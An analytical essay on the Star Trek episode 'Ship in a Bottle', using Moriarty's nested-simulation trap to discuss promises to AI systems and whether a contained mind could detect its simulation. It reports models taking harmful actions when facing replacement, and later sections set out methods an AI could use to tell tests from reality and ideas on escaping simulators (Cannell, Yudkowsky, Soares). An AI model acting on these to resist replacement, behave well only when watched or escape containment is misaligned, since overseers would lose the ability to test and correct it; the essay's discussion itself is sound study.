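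The pause did expose him to danger. He depended completely on a ship that repeatedly came under fire during those years, and on a crew who could have deleted an unfamiliar file to clear space. A sleeping person can be killed by such dangers without ever worrying about them. Nagel's argument covers a suspension that ends, but nobody had arranged for Moriarty's to end. If Barclay had traced the fault to some other part of the program, the suspension might have lasted as long as the ship did, which would have been hard to distinguish from death.

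### Whether the crew could have known

The crew believed Moriarty would feel nothing in storage. That would have been reasonable for an ordinary holodeck program, but he had just shown them that he wasn't one. They didn't know what had made him conscious, so they had no good reason to be sure that storage would stop him from being conscious.

Anaesthetists face a version of this problem with human patients. They often give a muscle relaxant along with the drug that causes unconsciousness, so a patient who wakes during surgery may be unable to move or speak. In 2014 a national audit by British and Irish anaesthetists estimated that patients later report awareness after about one in 19,000 general anaesthetics. Researchers can test for awareness during anaesthesia by using a tourniquet to keep the relaxant out of one forearm, then asking the patient to squeeze a hand. Far more patients respond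 than the audit's figure suggests, and most remember nothing afterwards. Lying still during surgery and reporting no distress later are therefore weaker evidence of unconsciousness than they seem.

In some ways the crew had an easier job, because a computer can record when a program runs, and a program that never runs probably feels nothing, even if a running one can. An engineer could have checked the log, or Picard could have woken Moriarty after a week and asked him. Either would have taken a few minutes. Another MetaFilter commenter asked why the crew didn't move him to a portable device and keep him active somewhere on Earth while the scientists worked. Moriarty had taken over a starship, so Picard had reason to be wary of running him on any computer that controlled something. A separate machine would have addressed most of that concern, and the memory module in the second episode is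 close to what the commenter suggested.

Picard's apology is sincere, but he could have found out what he admits he didn't know. He could hardly have been expected to foresee something so strange, but he deserves a little blame for never checking.

### Whether the delay broke the promise

By the time Moriarty wakes, Picard has kept the firm part of his promise, since Moriarty still exists. The part about leaving the holodeck applied only "when we know enough", and if the scientists failed, nobody knows enough yet. On a literal reading, Picard has not broken his promise, because it set no deadline.

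That reading is too generous, because someone who promises to do a thing when it becomes possible normally also takes on a duty to try. Otherwise the promise would be worth almost nothing. Contract law treats a missing date similarly. If the parties don't set a time, courts usually expect performance within a reasonable one. How long is reasonable depends on how much waiting harms the other person. Four years is a short time to work on a hard physics problem if Moriarty is asleep, but a very long time if he keeps waking up terrified.

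Picard could therefore keep his promise without finding a solution, provided he did not neglect the problem. If his account of the scientists is true, he tried, although he seems to have let the matter drop once they gave up. Much of the harm came from his never arranging to tell Moriarty how the work was going. Moriarty could not tell whether Picard had tried and failed or had done nothing for four years, and he assumed the worst.

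### Promises to real AI systems

A real company has since made a promise similar to the firm half of Picard's. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Anthropic also said it would interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model expresses, but it did not commit to acting on them. It later kept one retired model, Claude Opus 3, available to paying users.

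Picard would have understood one of Anthropic's reasons for preserving model weights. In tests, some of its models had taken harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, and a model that expects to be preserved may have less reason to resist. Stored weights are a file, however, and no computation happens until someone loads them onto a machine. Nobody has found anything in them like Moriarty's periods of waking. They also lack most of what the crew saved of Moriarty, because they don't contain the model's conversations with users.

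A developer may intend to keep a promise to an AI system but still struggle to get the system to believe it. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who writes about cooperation with AI, addresses this problem in *Being honest with AIs* (2025). He wants developers to be able to offer a model something in return for its help, even when its goals differ from theirs. But developers control what a model sees and remembers, and they routinely test it with invented scenarios, so a genuine offer looks just like another test. He proposes that companies publish a policy on when they will be honest with their models and reserve a particular phrase for statements they guarantee to be true. The phrase would work only if the company never misused it and the models had good reason to know that.

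Moriarty was better placed than those models when he made his decision. He controlled the ship's computer and could read its library, so he could have checked whether Picard usually kept his word. He lost that advantage when he gave back the controls, and after four years in storage he no longer trusted what Picard told him. The next time he took control of the ship, he refused to return it until he believed that he and the Countess had safely left in a shuttle.

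## How each side trapped the other in a simulated ship

By the time Picard, Data and Barclay come to the holodeck to apologise, Moriarty has his copy of the Enterprise ready, and they spend most of the episode inside it.

Throughout Moriarty's deception and the one Picard uses in response, Picard, Data and Barclay stay in the real ship's holodeck, while Moriarty and the Countess stay in the computer that runs it. The table shows which ship each of them appears to be on, leaving out the simulated crew.

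| Stage | Real ship | Moriarty's copy | Picard's copy | What they believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moriarty "leaves" the holodeck | Riker, La Forge and the rest of the crew | Picard, Data, Barclay, Moriarty, the Countess | Does not exist yet | Picard's party think they are on the real ship. Moriarty knows they are not. |
| Data discovers the copy | Riker and the crew, whose ship Moriarty now controls | The same five | Picard is preparing it | Picard's party know where they are. Moriarty thinks they are still fooled. |
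| The Countess passes on the false transporter method | Riker and the crew | Picard, Data, Barclay | Moriarty, the Countess | Moriarty and the Countess think the real Riker is beaming them out. |
| Moriarty releases the ship | Everyone except Moriarty and the Countess | Picard has ended it | Moriarty and the Countess, soon in the memory module | Moriarty and the Countess think they are exploring the real universe. |

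### Walking out of the door

Moriarty walks out of the holodeck just after Picard's book has vanished through the same door, and he stays whole.

Moriarty never leaves the holodeck, so the corridor beyond that door is almost certainly already simulated, and his program must have made the book disappear. In *The Next Generation, Season 6*, a fan blog review by Matthew and Kevin (2012), Matthew objected that the book vanishes at once, although a drawing had survived outside the holodeck in the first Moriarty episode and characters in another episode had faded slowly. If the corridor is simulated, Moriarty can make the book vanish however he likes. Picard expected it to vanish, so its disappearance made the door look real.

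During filming, Daniel Davis happened to walk into a fake corridor himself. *Observations in TNG*, Hillebrand and Schneider's fan study of the sets and props, notes that the Baker Street set was not attached to the ship's corridor, so the production crew put a separate piece of wall outside the door. That wall is four panels high, while the usual corridor wall is three and a half. After the cut, Davis is standing in the usual corridor.

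The simulated crew then provide the confirmation. Dr Crusher, who has replaced Pulaski, examines Moriarty and finds him human apart from some unusual DNA. La Forge, using the VISOR that lets him see, reports that Moriarty's molecules are holding together. A viewer on MetaFilter's *Star Trek* rewatch complained that Picard, Data and Barclay accept the false Crusher's word without comment. They were right to ask for tests, but La Forge's opinion adds nothing to hers, because Moriarty's program produces both. Treating one as confirmation of the other is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true, an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein.

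Moriarty then asks what sea the Enterprise sails, pretending not to know that it is a starship. His apparent ignorance makes him an unlikely suspect for having just built a simulated one, though Matthew thinks the pretence is of no use to him because he learned about the ship in the first episode.

Even suspicious viewers could miss that the ship was simulated. The Doux Reviews critic didn't believe it when Moriarty stepped off the holodeck and survived, but she blamed the script, so Data's explanation still surprised her. The director left one fair hint. The series normally cuts to the outside of the Enterprise between scenes, but according to DeCandido's *Star Trek* recap, no such shot appears from the moment Picard's party enters the holodeck until Moriarty speaks to the real Riker.

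### The theft of the command codes

After Picard refuses to give the Countess a mind, he goes to the bridge, where the crew are about to launch probes towards two colliding planets. The controls stop responding. Moriarty announces that he controls the ship and demands that Picard get the Countess off the holodeck. If nobody moves the ship, the collision will destroy it in about five hours. Moriarty would die too, but he claims he doesn't want to live without her.

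At this point Moriarty is bluffing, because he controls only a simulated bridge facing a simulated collision. The threat is easy to believe because the real Enterprise has come to watch the same two planets, and it will become real once he has the real ship. It is less believable that the planets would merge into a star, which a MetaFilter viewer estimated would take about 83 times the mass of Jupiter.

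Because of the deadline, Moriarty's captives work on two problems. Data and Barclay look for a way to beam objects off the holodeck, which Moriarty really does want. Picard also privately asks La Forge to find a way around the lockout. Moriarty didn't have to suggest this, because any captain who had lost his ship would try to get it back. Moriarty boasts that he has them "running around like rats in a maze".

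The false La Forge soon reports that he can restore control. When Picard speaks his command codes, nothing seems to happen, but Moriarty now has the codes and uses them to take over the real ship.

People now lose bank passwords in much the same way. A criminal builds a page that looks like the bank's, and the customer types a real password into it. This works however good the bank's defences are, because the thief never attacks them. Designers of computer systems worried about false login screens well before there were websites. To counter them, Microsoft made Windows NT users press Ctrl, Alt and Delete before logging in. Only the operating system can respond to that combination, so a program that imitates the login screen can't intercept it. Picard has no such safeguard on the holodeck, where every button he presses and every word he speaks goes through Moriarty's program first.

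Mission Log, a podcast that works through the Star Trek episodes in order, discussed several problems with the codes, and one listener agreed that there were many. An obvious one is why Moriarty needs them, since he shook the ship in the first episode without any. Perhaps his old machine could only reach attitude control, or perhaps the crew had since blocked that access. Memory Alpha says that Moriarty replaces the codes with his own so that he can override any command, but it puts this before Picard has spoken. Moriarty had no need to replace codes on a simulated ship, so the change makes more sense after the theft, when it would have stopped Riker from taking the ship back.

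The Enterprise's design is harder to excuse. A viewer on MetaFilter compared it to an airliner whose seat-back entertainment is wired into the flight controls.

### A gatekeeper inside the box

Moriarty pleads with Picard, his gatekeeper, on the Countess's behalf, but Picard refuses. If Moriarty had asked for the command codes, Picard would certainly have refused that too.

Moriarty never asks Picard for his command codes. He chooses what Picard sees, and Picard responds sensibly to it. Picard speaks the codes to take the ship away from Moriarty, so his determination to contain Moriarty defeats him. A captain who had given up and waited for the deadline would have kept his codes.

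Moriarty's plan depended on Picard entering the holodeck in person. Picard could have spoken to him over a screen from the bridge, as Riker later had to. Moriarty could then have lied about anything on the holodeck, but he could not have put Picard on a simulated bridge. Picard went in person because he owed Moriarty an apology and because the holodeck door had nearly always led back to the ship. He took Data, the android who was supposed to be able to see through a holodeck simulation, and Barclay, the engineer who knew holodecks best.

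Picard can apparently unlock the whole ship alone. Overriding the holodeck's safety limits requires a second officer, but the same rule for the ship would have helped only if that officer had stayed outside the simulation, since Data was inside it with Picard.

### How Data finds out

For their experiment, Barclay sets three pattern enhancers, devices that help a transporter lock on to its target, around a chair in the Baker Street room. TrekCore's *Episode Quotes* quotes a doubtful La Forge as saying, "Just because our transporters are real doesn't mean it's gonna work." Both the transporter and this La Forge are simulated. The chair falls apart as soon as the transport finishes.

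Data hopes to learn something from the failure, so he opens the transporter log and finds it empty. A transport that goes wrong should still leave a record. A transport that never happened leaves none, and the holodeck had only removed one picture of a chair and put up another. Moriarty's program imitated what people would look at during a transport and omitted what the machine would have written down. (The remastered episode displays log number 721 where the dialogue has 759. Hillebrand and Schneider list that as a production mistake, and it isn't another clue.)

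The log could be empty because it is broken, but La Forge's handedness shows that he is a holodeck character. Data sees him use his left hand to work a padd, a handheld computer, and then to catch something Data tosses him. The real La Forge is right-handed. At the start of the episode, Data and La Forge had called Barclay to the holodeck because a left-handed character in the Holmes program had become right-handed. The holodeck was reversing its characters' handedness, so a simulated La Forge should be left-handed.

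Matthew finds this absurd. He writes that he often catches things with his left hand, and that a box of matches is a poor reason to reject reality. He has a point about the catch. If, to use invented numbers, a right-handed man catches with his left hand one time in four and a reversed character does so three times in four, the catch would only triple the odds of the holodeck explanation over the ordinary one. That isn't much support for so strange a conclusion. The padd is better evidence because people rarely switch hands for careful work. Kevin suggested that the writers should have had La Forge use a padd with the wrong hand, and in DeCandido's account Data notices almost exactly that before he throws anything.

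The clues are also stronger together. An injured right hand would explain both the padd and the catch but not the empty log, and a faulty log would explain only the empty log. Neither would explain how Moriarty, a hologram, had walked down a corridor. If they are all still on the holodeck, that would explain every clue.

Data tells Picard that Moriarty never left the holodeck and "neither did we." He throws his communicator badge at the engine, and the holodeck's yellow grid briefly appears where it strikes.

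TrekToday suggests that Moriarty caused the fault in the Holmes program himself to attract attention. If so, he created the clue that exposed him. Tim Lynch had expected a similar explanation when he reviewed the episode in 1993, but decided that the fault was a convenient coincidence. A coincidence seems more likely, since if Moriarty had reversed the characters on purpose, he would surely have corrected La Forge.

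### What Data and Moriarty should have noticed

DeCandido's main objection is that Data takes hours to realise he is in a simulation, although the first episode of the series established that he could see through the holodeck's illusions. Once he does work out the truth, he knows exactly where the wall is. Data might detect the wall only when he looks for it, and in the first episode he already knew he was on a holodeck. That is a weak defence for an android who notices which hand a colleague uses, and the plot depends on his being fooled.

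The badge also bothered viewers. One on MetaFilter pointed out that people play baseball on the holodeck without hitting the walls. Another replied that a holodeck baseball is part of the program, whereas the badge came from outside. That explanation works reasonably well, because the computer can make its own ball seem to travel any distance, but a real badge keeps going until it hits something.

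The false officers' behavior is a better hint than either. DeCandido noticed that they are slightly flat, and that La Forge, who normally leads any engineering discussion, can hardly follow Data's idea about the transporter. When Data reveals the truth in front of him, this La Forge stands helplessly until Picard excuses him, then wanders off. Several MetaFilter viewers found the moment creepy.

It also exposes a flaw in Moriarty's plan. A member of his simulated crew has just heard Data explain the deception, but Moriarty doesn't find out. He had designed the copy of the ship to keep its captives convinced, and had apparently not planned for them to realize it was fake. An instruction to warn him if they said "holodeck" might have made his plan succeed.

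### Picard's copy

Picard can't leave the simulation even after he discovers it, because Moriarty now controls the real ship and its holodeck. Moriarty copied the whole ship, however, so Picard has a working holodeck inside the simulation.

A simulated transporter can't move anybody, but a simulated holodeck can work because a holodeck only has to produce convincing scenes. It can show a user a starship even though it is itself part of a simulation. By including a holodeck in the simulated ship, Moriarty had given his prisoners a working copy of the tool he used against them.

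Picard programs it to imitate the real Enterprise, with its own Riker, transporter room and shuttle bay. He then visits the Countess in the Baker Street room and tells her his officers have found a way to beam holodeck matter into the real world by "uncoupling the Heisenberg compensators". In Star Trek, these compensators are the part of the transporter that gets around Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely anyone can know both where a particle is and how it is moving, but the show doesn't explain how they work. DeCandido calls the method rubbish, and within the story Picard has made it up.

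Picard tells the Countess that he won't have the transporter adjusted until Moriarty gives back the ship. In Lynch's account, he also asks her to keep the discovery from Moriarty and help get the ship to safety. According to Lynch, DeCandido and Memory Alpha, she goes straight to Moriarty and tells him. In TrekToday's account, Moriarty is listening in.

The request for secrecy makes the lie convincing. If Picard had offered the method to Moriarty directly, Moriarty might have wondered why. Instead he hears it from the woman he loves, as a secret that Picard wanted to keep. He also thinks he can take the idea to Riker and avoid giving up the ship. Confidence tricksters have long relied on victims who think they are getting away with something, and Moriarty accepts because he believes he is cheating Picard.

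Moriarty also believes what he wants to believe, as Picard had. Picard wanted his ship back, and La Forge offered a way to get it. Moriarty wants a way off the holodeck, and the captives he ordered to find one seem to have done so. Each checks whether the plan might fail, but not whether the person offering it is real.

Riker appears to carry out the transport, and Moriarty and the Countess find themselves on a transporter pad. Lynch eventually worked out that the program left them where they were and changed the room around them. He couldn't see how Picard had got the Countess into the second copy, but her presence there is easier to explain than Moriarty's. She was already in the Baker Street room, which is on the simulated holodeck. Moriarty had been moving about the false ship, and her news gave him a reason to stay in the room with her.

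The false Riker behaves as the real one would, and a more obliging Riker might have made Moriarty suspicious. He demands the ship back, but Moriarty refuses to return it until he and the Countess are safely away in a shuttle. Riker reluctantly gives in and advises them to head for Meles II because the shuttle's range is limited.

Matthew thinks Moriarty should have been suspicious anyway, because the computer made him clever enough to beat Data, he had a direct connection to the ship, and he had played the same trick on someone else a few hours earlier. His mistake is easier to understand if he still thought Picard was fooled, since Picard would have had no reason to build a simulated ship if he believed he was on the real one. But Moriarty could have tested his own belief by asking Riker something only the real Riker knew.

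### The last call to the real Riker

Most summaries call both the real and the simulated Riker "Riker", so they don't show when Moriarty stops talking to the real one. Memory Alpha describes two calls. In the first, after the theft of the codes, Moriarty asks Riker about his progress, tells him about the experiment with the chair, and reminds him that Moriarty himself has nothing to lose if the planets destroy the ship. Moriarty then returns to the Countess, hears about the compensators, summons the arch and calls Riker again.

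The first call reaches the real bridge. DeCandido identifies this Riker as the real one, and the exterior shots of the ship resume just before the call. Riker assigns the real La Forge to the transporter problem. His crew can't storm the holodeck because Moriarty has blocked a corridor with a force field.

The second call almost certainly doesn't reach the real ship. Lynch dates Moriarty's time in Picard's program from Picard's conversation with the Countess, which comes before the call. The plan would also make little sense if the call were real, because the real Riker would have been ordered to make a meaningless adjustment to a real transporter, and Picard had no way to tell him to play along. So Moriarty last speaks to the real Riker before returning to the Baker Street room, and he makes all his arrangements about the compensators, the shuttle and the handover with a simulation.

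Viewers can't rely on exterior shots to tell the real ship from a simulated one in this scene. The episode shows the shuttle leaving the Enterprise from outside, although this happens in Picard's simulated copy of the ship. Hillebrand and Schneider noticed that the shuttle changes model for one shot. This happened because the producers reused footage from an older episode.

The real La Forge apparently never tries the original idea of beaming something off the holodeck. Data and Barclay had tested it only on a simulated transporter that couldn't transport anything, so they learned nothing about whether it would work on a real one. A Mission Log listener wondered what would have happened if somebody had tried it for real, and called the omission a possible lost opportunity for science.

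### Whether a release inside a copy could free the real ship

Once the shuttle is clear, Moriarty gives back control, and the real Enterprise is free. It isn't obvious that this should work, because he gives the order inside a simulation nested in another simulation, where it would normally affect only the simulated computer. If the real ship had stayed locked, Picard would have been in a worse position than before, with the planets still closing on each other and the only man who could release the ship flying away.

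Picard's program may record the new codes as Moriarty gives them up, just as Moriarty's program recorded Picard's. But Picard is still inside Moriarty's copy, so he would need a way to get the codes to the real computer.

The simpler explanation is that Moriarty's control never depended on where he seemed to be. He and both copies of the ship run on the same real computer, and DeCandido describes him linking himself to that computer to return control. If he controls the real ship through a connection between his own program and its systems, he can give up that control even from inside a simulation.

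This explanation makes Matthew's objection harder to answer. A connection that could release the real ship should also have shown Moriarty that no real transporter had operated and no real shuttle had left. The trick only works if Picard's program passed Moriarty's commands to the real ship while feeding him false information. That is possible. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, sent harmful commands to the machines while replaying normal readings to their monitoring equipment. But Picard's crew would have had to arrange this within hours, on a computer that Moriarty controlled, and the episode doesn't show anyone doing so.

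The next events at least confirm that the release was genuine. Picard walks into the false shuttle bay and ends his own program, and Riker, Worf and the bay disappear. He steps out into Moriarty's copy, tells Data and Barclay that the plan has worked, and orders the computer to end that program too. It does, and the three of them are standing on the real holodeck.

### Moving the pair into the memory module

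Shutting down Moriarty's simulated ship should have ended everything inside it, including the shuttle carrying Moriarty and the Countess. They survive, so their program must have been running separately by then. In Lynch's summary, Picard saves their program before he shuts down the simulated ship, which is the only safe order.

The boxes within boxes that Ronald D. Moore drew for the other writers are a good guide to what the characters see, but not to what the computer is doing. The computer is running several programs on one machine, and it can keep one after closing another. Engineers do something similar with virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. They can move a running virtual machine to different hardware with a pause so short that the programs inside usually keep working normally.

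Barclay pulls a small cube from the holodeck's wall unit, with the program still running in it, and plugs it into a larger device, the enhancement module. According to DeCandido's recap, this device provides enough active memory to keep the pair going for a lifetime. TrekToday instead describes Barclay as having programmed a lifetime's worth of experiences. With enough memory, the computer could generate new places as the travellers reached them, as a holodeck does, whereas a stock of prepared experiences could run out. DeCandido's version would suit two explorers better, and Barclay would hardly have had time to program a lifetime of experiences.

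Matthew asks how a box that he guesses is a hundredth the size of the ship's computer can hold two conscious minds. He argues that either the crew have cruelly reduced those minds or any desktop device in the 24th century can support a person. But unlike the ship's computer, the box doesn't have to run a starship or entertain a thousand people. It needs to simulate only what two passengers can see from a shuttle.

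The module also has no projectors. On the holodeck, Moriarty had a body of light and force that Picard could stand beside and talk to. In the module, Kevin suggests, the program can keep processing what Moriarty experiences without displaying any of it. *Mark Watches 'The Next Generation'- S06E12* describes the pair as confined once more to a single room, but nobody else can enter this one. To speak to Moriarty again, Picard would have to put him back on a holodeck or appear inside the simulation as another character.

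## Could a simulated captive discover the deception?

As their shuttle leaves the false Enterprise, Moriarty promises the Countess that they will see Earth one day, according to Memory Alpha. They have a lifetime of travel in which to notice that something is wrong. Nobody outside is likely to tell them, so they would have to find out from inside the memory module.

### What Moriarty could check

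Moriarty and the Countess could not discover the deception by throwing something at a wall, as Data did with his badge, because they own nothing that came from outside the simulation and the module has no wall to hit.

Moriarty could look for contradictions instead. He could visit a town twice, or ask two people separately about a wedding they both attended. A program can pass tests like these by keeping good records. It would more likely fail because of an error nobody thought to correct. If Barclay never repaired the fault that made holodeck characters use the wrong hand, about nine strangers in ten would be left-handed, and Moriarty has read enough about people to know that this is unusual.

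The size of the universe need not reveal the deception, since the program has to simulate only what its two passengers can see. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), Jacob Cannell, who writes about brain-like AI, describes simulations built on this principle. The computing power they need grows with the number of observers and barely depends on the size of the world.

Strangers are harder to simulate convincingly. The false officers on Moriarty's simulated Enterprise were slightly flat, and they had to convince people for only a few hours. Moriarty's own simulation has to convince him for decades, and he is a mathematician. He could publish a proof with a subtle error and wait for somebody to notice. The program would then have to supply a character able to find the error, or a believable reason why nobody had.

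He might also try to fill the module's memory. A program can rebuild the same planet from a short set of rules whenever a visitor returns, so it needs to store only those rules and any changes visitors make. Moriarty could write down digits and check years later whether they were still the same. But if he wrote one digit every second for fifty years, he would produce about 1.6 billion, which fit in less than a gigabyte, a small fraction of a present-day phone's storage. The shuttle's computer could write faster, but if it chose the digits by a rule, the program would need to store only the rule. Rolling dice to choose them would not help either, because the program controls the dice and could generate the rolls by a rule too.

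A second holodeck would be a more promising tool. If Moriarty found one at a starbase and ran an enormous simulation on it, the module would have to run that simulation too. The program could avoid this by announcing that the holodeck was closed for repairs, which would be plausible because the Enterprise's own holodecks often malfunctioned.

### Weighing a planet that does not exist

A scientific measurement is a stricter check, because one result predicts another. Suppose the travellers find an uncharted planet the size of Earth, with a small moon 100,000 kilometres from the planet's centre. Moriarty times the moon and finds that it goes round in about 3.6 days. Newton's law of gravity then gives him the planet's mass:

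M = 4π²r³ / GT²

Here r is the moon's distance from the planet, T is the time it takes to complete an orbit, and G is the gravitational constant. The planet's mass, M, comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, about the same as Earth's. Gravity on the surface should be GM/R², where R is the planet's radius, or about 9.8 metres per second squared. A pendulum one metre long should therefore take about two seconds to swing out and back. Moriarty lands and tests this with a weight on a string.

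The program has no real planet to measure, but it will pass the test if it set a mass at the start and calculated both the moon's orbit and the pendulum's swing from it. A badly designed program might have set them separately, giving the moon a 1.8-day orbit for visual effect and using Earth's gravity on the ground because holodeck users expect it. An orbit that fast implies four times the mass, so the pendulum should take one second. If it took two, Moriarty would have found an inconsistency in the simulation.

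The simulated planet has no true mass against which Moriarty could check his measurements, so the program only has to give him answers that agree with each other. This gets harder as he measures more. Gravity varies slightly with the density of the rock below, for example, so he could use a careful survey to predict what a drill will bring up. The program would stay consistent automatically if it calculated everything from basic physics, but that would take a great deal of computation. Generating answers only when he takes a measurement would take much less, but the program would have to reconcile each new answer with every earlier one.

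Some answers are also very hard to fake. To predict how 300 quantum particles will behave together, an ordinary computer may have to keep track of 2³⁰⁰ numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Real particles behave that way without this calculation. If Moriarty built a machine from such particles and used it to find the factors of a very large number, he could check the result by multiplying them together, so a program that couldn't factor the number couldn't fake the result.

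The essay *When can we trust model evaluations?* applies the same idea to real AI. Some features of the world are easier to check than to fake, so a model that is quite cautious should be better at telling a test from real use than its testers are at fooling it.

The program's one good defence is to let the experiment fail. Quantum equipment is delicate, and experimenters usually blame the equipment when it doesn't work. Moriarty would need a long series of failures, perhaps always with numbers of the same size, before he had much reason to suspect that his world was simulated. The episode also doesn't explain what kind of computer the module contains, and a 24th-century device might do the calculation easily.

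### A mind that has never heard of computers

A captive would run these checks only if it already suspected something, and Cannell proposed raising minds that never would. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), he described a community of AIs brought up in a virtual world where they would rationally believe they were human. They wouldn't try to escape because they would have no reason to think they were confined. The operators would avoid direct contact, erase flaws, listen to the AIs' thoughts and rewind time when necessary. They could also alter the world's science, making brains look more powerful and computers weaker, so that the inhabitants would take longer to invent AI themselves.

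Cannell admitted that as the AIs grew faster and cleverer, they would become harder to monitor and more likely to detect flaws in the simulation. But he didn't think the operators would have to keep up the deception forever. They could eventually promote the most ethical AIs and tell them about the simulation.

By 2022 his main purpose was to test safely whether an AI would use great power for other people's benefit or its own. At the end of one of his imagined worlds, the winner can give up its own life to revive everyone else, or keep permanent power while the others stay dead. The choice is informative only if the winner thinks it is real, because an AI that suspects a test has a selfish reason to behave well.

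The inhabitants would therefore live in low-technology worlds, with magic in place of engineering, and would lack words for computation and simulation. Cannell compares them to a genius born in a village around 400 BCE, who might at best become a Pythagoras or a Plato but would more likely become a farmer. He worries more about religion. People have repeatedly come to believe that a god is watching and will judge them after death. A simulated society that reached this conclusion would be roughly right, and that would spoil the experiment.

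This could plausibly keep a mind of roughly human ability ignorant, because people took a long time to develop an idea as odd as simulation. But developers now build AI very differently. The leading models learn from huge quantities of human writing, including a good deal about computers, simulations and AI tests. Current models often recognise artificial tests, and OpenAI has published examples of a model reasoning about how its answer will be scored.

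### Working out the outside from very little

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, makes it look much harder to keep a captive ignorant. In the story, the stars begin to flicker, one a second, in a pattern that people on Earth can read as binary digits. After about six weeks they have some four million digits, which form a grid. The population has an average IQ of 140, and its scientists spend ten years studying the grid before a second one arrives.

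By the third grid, humanity has worked out much of the physics of another universe, which has five dimensions. People later conclude that their own universe is a simulation on a computer there. The beings who run it are slow and rather dim. Humanity pretends to be stupid, learns their psychology, persuades them to give it access to their internet, and has tiny machines built in their world. From the first conversation to the end, this takes three of the beings' days and half a billion years of human time.

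The aliens wrongly assume that a small amount of data can reveal only a small amount. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame. He means only that the theory would be on its list of possibilities. The video could do little to confirm it, because for an object falling near the Earth's surface, Einstein's corrections to Newton are around one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to show.

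Yudkowsky accepts that one bit of data can be expected to rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, and that it reveals nothing about unrelated matters. A captive's chances of discovering the deception therefore depend on how closely the simulated world is connected to the world outside, as well as on the captive's intelligence.

Cannell answered the story in the comments under his 2010 proposal. The story's plot depends on the aliens revealing themselves by sending a message. If information enters a simulated world only once, when the builders make it, and only flows out after that, the inhabitants never get a message to decode. In a 2022 footnote, he granted that a superintelligence with vast computing power might still infer roughly what the outside world is like from one short lifetime. But he thought this would take about as much computing as a whole civilisation has,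 and that the operators would notice.

His reply addresses the flickering stars but not what the builders put in at the start. Any world that people design will contain traces of them, such as units that suit their bodies or stories that resemble theirs. One commenter asked whether a group of ten-year-olds could deceive a brilliant adult in the same way, and later argued that anything but a very simple starting point would look designed. Cannell pointed out that nobody knows they are not in a simulation now. That is fair, but people are not much cleverer than whoever might have built such a simulation.

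### A captive with a reason to keep checking

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discussed a related plan in "Distinguishing test from training" (2022). Some people had suggested keeping an AI obedient by leaving it unsure whether it was still in training. Even after its release, the AI would avoid betraying its trainers in case they were still watching and would penalise it.

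Soares asks readers to imagine that slow, dim aliens have put a copy of their mind through a series of nested simulations, and to think how they would know when they had finally got out. His own answers include these:

- Reality is the first place big enough to explain how the captive and its captors came to exist.
- It contains far more computing power than the captive does, which experiments with flowing liquids, for example, could confirm.
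- It responds intelligently on a large scale. If the captive makes brilliant trades on a stock market, a billion other trades follow, made by people with their own reasons.
- Its basic laws are simple, while an invented world is full of arbitrary choices.

He thinks deception is possible. The captors could alter the captive's mind to falsify the result of every check, so that it remembered seeing a huge universe without having seen one. But the captive could make this difficult by factoring a large number and using the factors throughout its later plans, so that a false memory of them would cause failures everywhere. Because the plan requires the AI to know that its trainers have deceived it, they should expect it to take precautions.

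The check on computing power is weaker than Soares suggests when the captive runs on the same machine as its world. A commenter on Cannell's 2010 proposal pointed out that a simulation can pause for a day to calculate some massive event, and the people inside won't notice. Their clocks and thoughts stop too. Even if the module took a week to do the pendulum calculation, Moriarty would see the weight swing at once. Slow hardware is therefore easy to hide, but too little memory is not, and some calculations would take longer than any machine could last.

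### How Moriarty differs

Moriarty is almost the opposite of Cannell's villagers. He knows what a holodeck is, has lived in one, and has built a simulated starship that fooled Data for hours. He also knows that Picard had every reason to want him contained. Cannell told his critics that a captive who knows about its captors is a fundamentally different problem. In 2022 he conceded that a fully informed, moderately superhuman AI could be hard to hold in a simulation, and he advised against trying. Picard could not follow that advice because Moriarty already knew about simulations by the time Picard needed one to hold him.

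Moriarty's task is also much easier than that of the people in Yudkowsky's story, who had to reconstruct the physics of another universe. He already knows a great deal about the outside and needs to answer only one yes-or-no question.

But Moriarty has two handicaps. He has never been in the real world, so he can compare the module only with what he has read in the ship's library, and the crew could have given the module a copy of that. He also believes he has escaped. In TrekCore's quotations from the episode, he tells Picard that he cannot bear to be left in a world he knows to be an illusion. That gives him a strong reason to check whether he got out, but an equally strong reason to avoid checking, since he might learn that he didn't.

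Moriarty would probably work it out if he ever started to look, unless the crew had arranged for the program to alter his memories. The episode gives no hint that they did. He is clever, he has decades, and the crew built the module in a hurry. Echevarria, who wrote the episode, seems to have agreed. According to Memory Alpha, he later thought that a sequel the staff proposed for the next season would have had Moriarty realise he had been duped. In a licensed novel, *The Light Fantastic*, Moriarty learns the truth by accident when the Enterprise crashes and the module loses some of its data.

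Whether it matters to Moriarty if he never finds out is a separate question.

### Barclay's order

Once Moriarty is safely in the module, Picard tells his officers that their own reality "might be nothing more than an elaborate simulation" running in a device on someone else's table. In TrekToday's account, most of them laugh. Barclay waits until he is alone, says, "Computer, end program," and laughs at himself when nothing happens.

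Barclay's order to end the program could reveal only that he was still on a holodeck that accepted his commands, in which case the scene would vanish and he would see the yellow grid. The test was reasonable, because he had been in nearly that position earlier the same day. But Moriarty controlled that earlier program, and Barclay could not have ended it by asking, since a captor who builds a false ship has no reason to let the prisoner switch it off.

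Suppose Barclay thinks there is one chance in a hundred that he is still on the holodeck, and that half of all such programs would obey an order to end. If he gave the order and nothing happened, the chance would fall to about one in two hundred. If only one program in ten would obey, it would fall to only about one in 111, so the test would tell him very little. Moriarty would learn as little by giving the same order in his shuttle, even if he repeated it every day.

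The test is even worse if Barclay is himself part of the program, as Moriarty is. A successful order would then end Barclay too, so the only result he could ever observe is the silence he gets. The test is also risky. The people in Yudkowsky's story decide not to look for bugs in their universe in case they accidentally shut themselves down.

TrekToday notices that the episode ends almost as soon as Barclay has laughed. For the audience, at least, the computer did what he asked.

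### The simulation argument

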